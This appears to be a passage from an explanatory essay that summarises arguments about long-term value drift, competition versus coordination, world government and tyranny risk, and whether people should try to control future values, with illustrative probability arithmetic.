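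Assadi thinks that a world government, strong coordination between countries or a strong advantage for defenders could each prevent an evolutionary future. If he is right that at least one of them is necessary, then

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no government) × P(no coordination) × P(no defensive advantage)

where each probability after the first supposes that the earlier conditions have failed too. Someone who puts each at 70 per cent has to accept at least a 34 per cent chance that humanity will not choose its future, leaving aside extinction and AI takeover. To get that minimum down to 5 per cent, she would have to put each at about 37 per cent. Assadi doesn't defend particular numbers, but thinks it would be a serious mistake to rule the possibility out.

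He also doubts that people can do much about it. If competition shapes history more than decisions do, deciding to stop it may not achieve much. It could also do harm, because promoting a world government would increase the risk of global tyranny. He quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that a global totalitarian state could stagnate without falling behind any rival, and that its rulers would find it easier to avoid all change than to identify the changes that threatened them.

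Garfinkel suggests three more precise worries about badly handled AI. Even the most powerful people might lose influence over their own lives, future people might be unusually dissatisfied with the world, or humanity might miss a rare chance to coordinate and choose what comes next. He illustrates the first worry with *The Matrix*, a film in which machines keep humans in a simulated world. Those humans may have no less influence over the distant future than foragers had 20,000 years ago, but they have much less control over their own lives.

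Only the missed chance is about choosing the long-term future, and Garfinkel adds that missing it is bad only if the people choosing would have done better than chance and competition. Some people who want to preserve present values seem to assume that any choice would be better than none. Others may value the freedom to choose for its own sake, but then they have to count later generations' freedom too. If people alive now fixed the future permanently, they would be the first generation to have that freedom and would take it from all later ones.

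All three worries would remain even if AI systems did exactly what their users wanted. Garfinkel compares a missed chance to coordinate over AI with the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of nuclear weapons. The plan failed for political reasons that better engineering would not have fixed.

### If drift would leave nothing of value

Barnett's and Carlsmith's arguments can both start from the premise that, even without AI, values would drift until the world was worthless by present standards. Barnett infers that preventing an AI takeover would gain much less than people think, while Carlsmith infers that people who care about the future need more control over it.

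The two inferences are compatible. If values will drift whatever we do, trying to control them is useless and Barnett's conclusion holds. But if control might work, it is more valuable the worse drift would be. Raising the chance of permanently preserving present values by one percentage point adds 9,900 year-equivalents if a year under drifted values is worth nothing, about 6,900 if it is worth 30 per cent as much as a year under present values, and 990 if it is worth 90 per cent as much. Someone who expects to be fairly happy with their descendants' values therefore has little reason to try to control them.

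Carlsmith doesn't fully accept the premise, and the conclusion makes him uncomfortable. Some arithmetic supports the discomfort. Suppose an attempt at control makes it one percentage point more likely that good values last for the whole million years, but also makes permanent tyranny more likely. The table gives the number of percentage points of added risk that would cancel the benefit, if either result would replace a future in which present values lasted 10,000 years and then drifted:

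| Worth of a drifted year | If a year of tyranny is worth 0 | If a year of tyranny is worth −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 0.98 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 0.53 |

A person who thinks drift and tyranny are both worthless would accept almost any risk of tyranny for a small chance of success. If she thinks tyranny is as bad as a good future is good, she should refuse to add even one point of risk for each point of benefit. Her view of drift might be the same in both cases, so before acting on Carlsmith's conclusion, she would need to know how bad the failures of control could be, as well as how bad drift would be without control.

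Carlsmith thinks people who work on the values of AI systems should feel the same discomfort, because they too are trying to decide what later minds will want.
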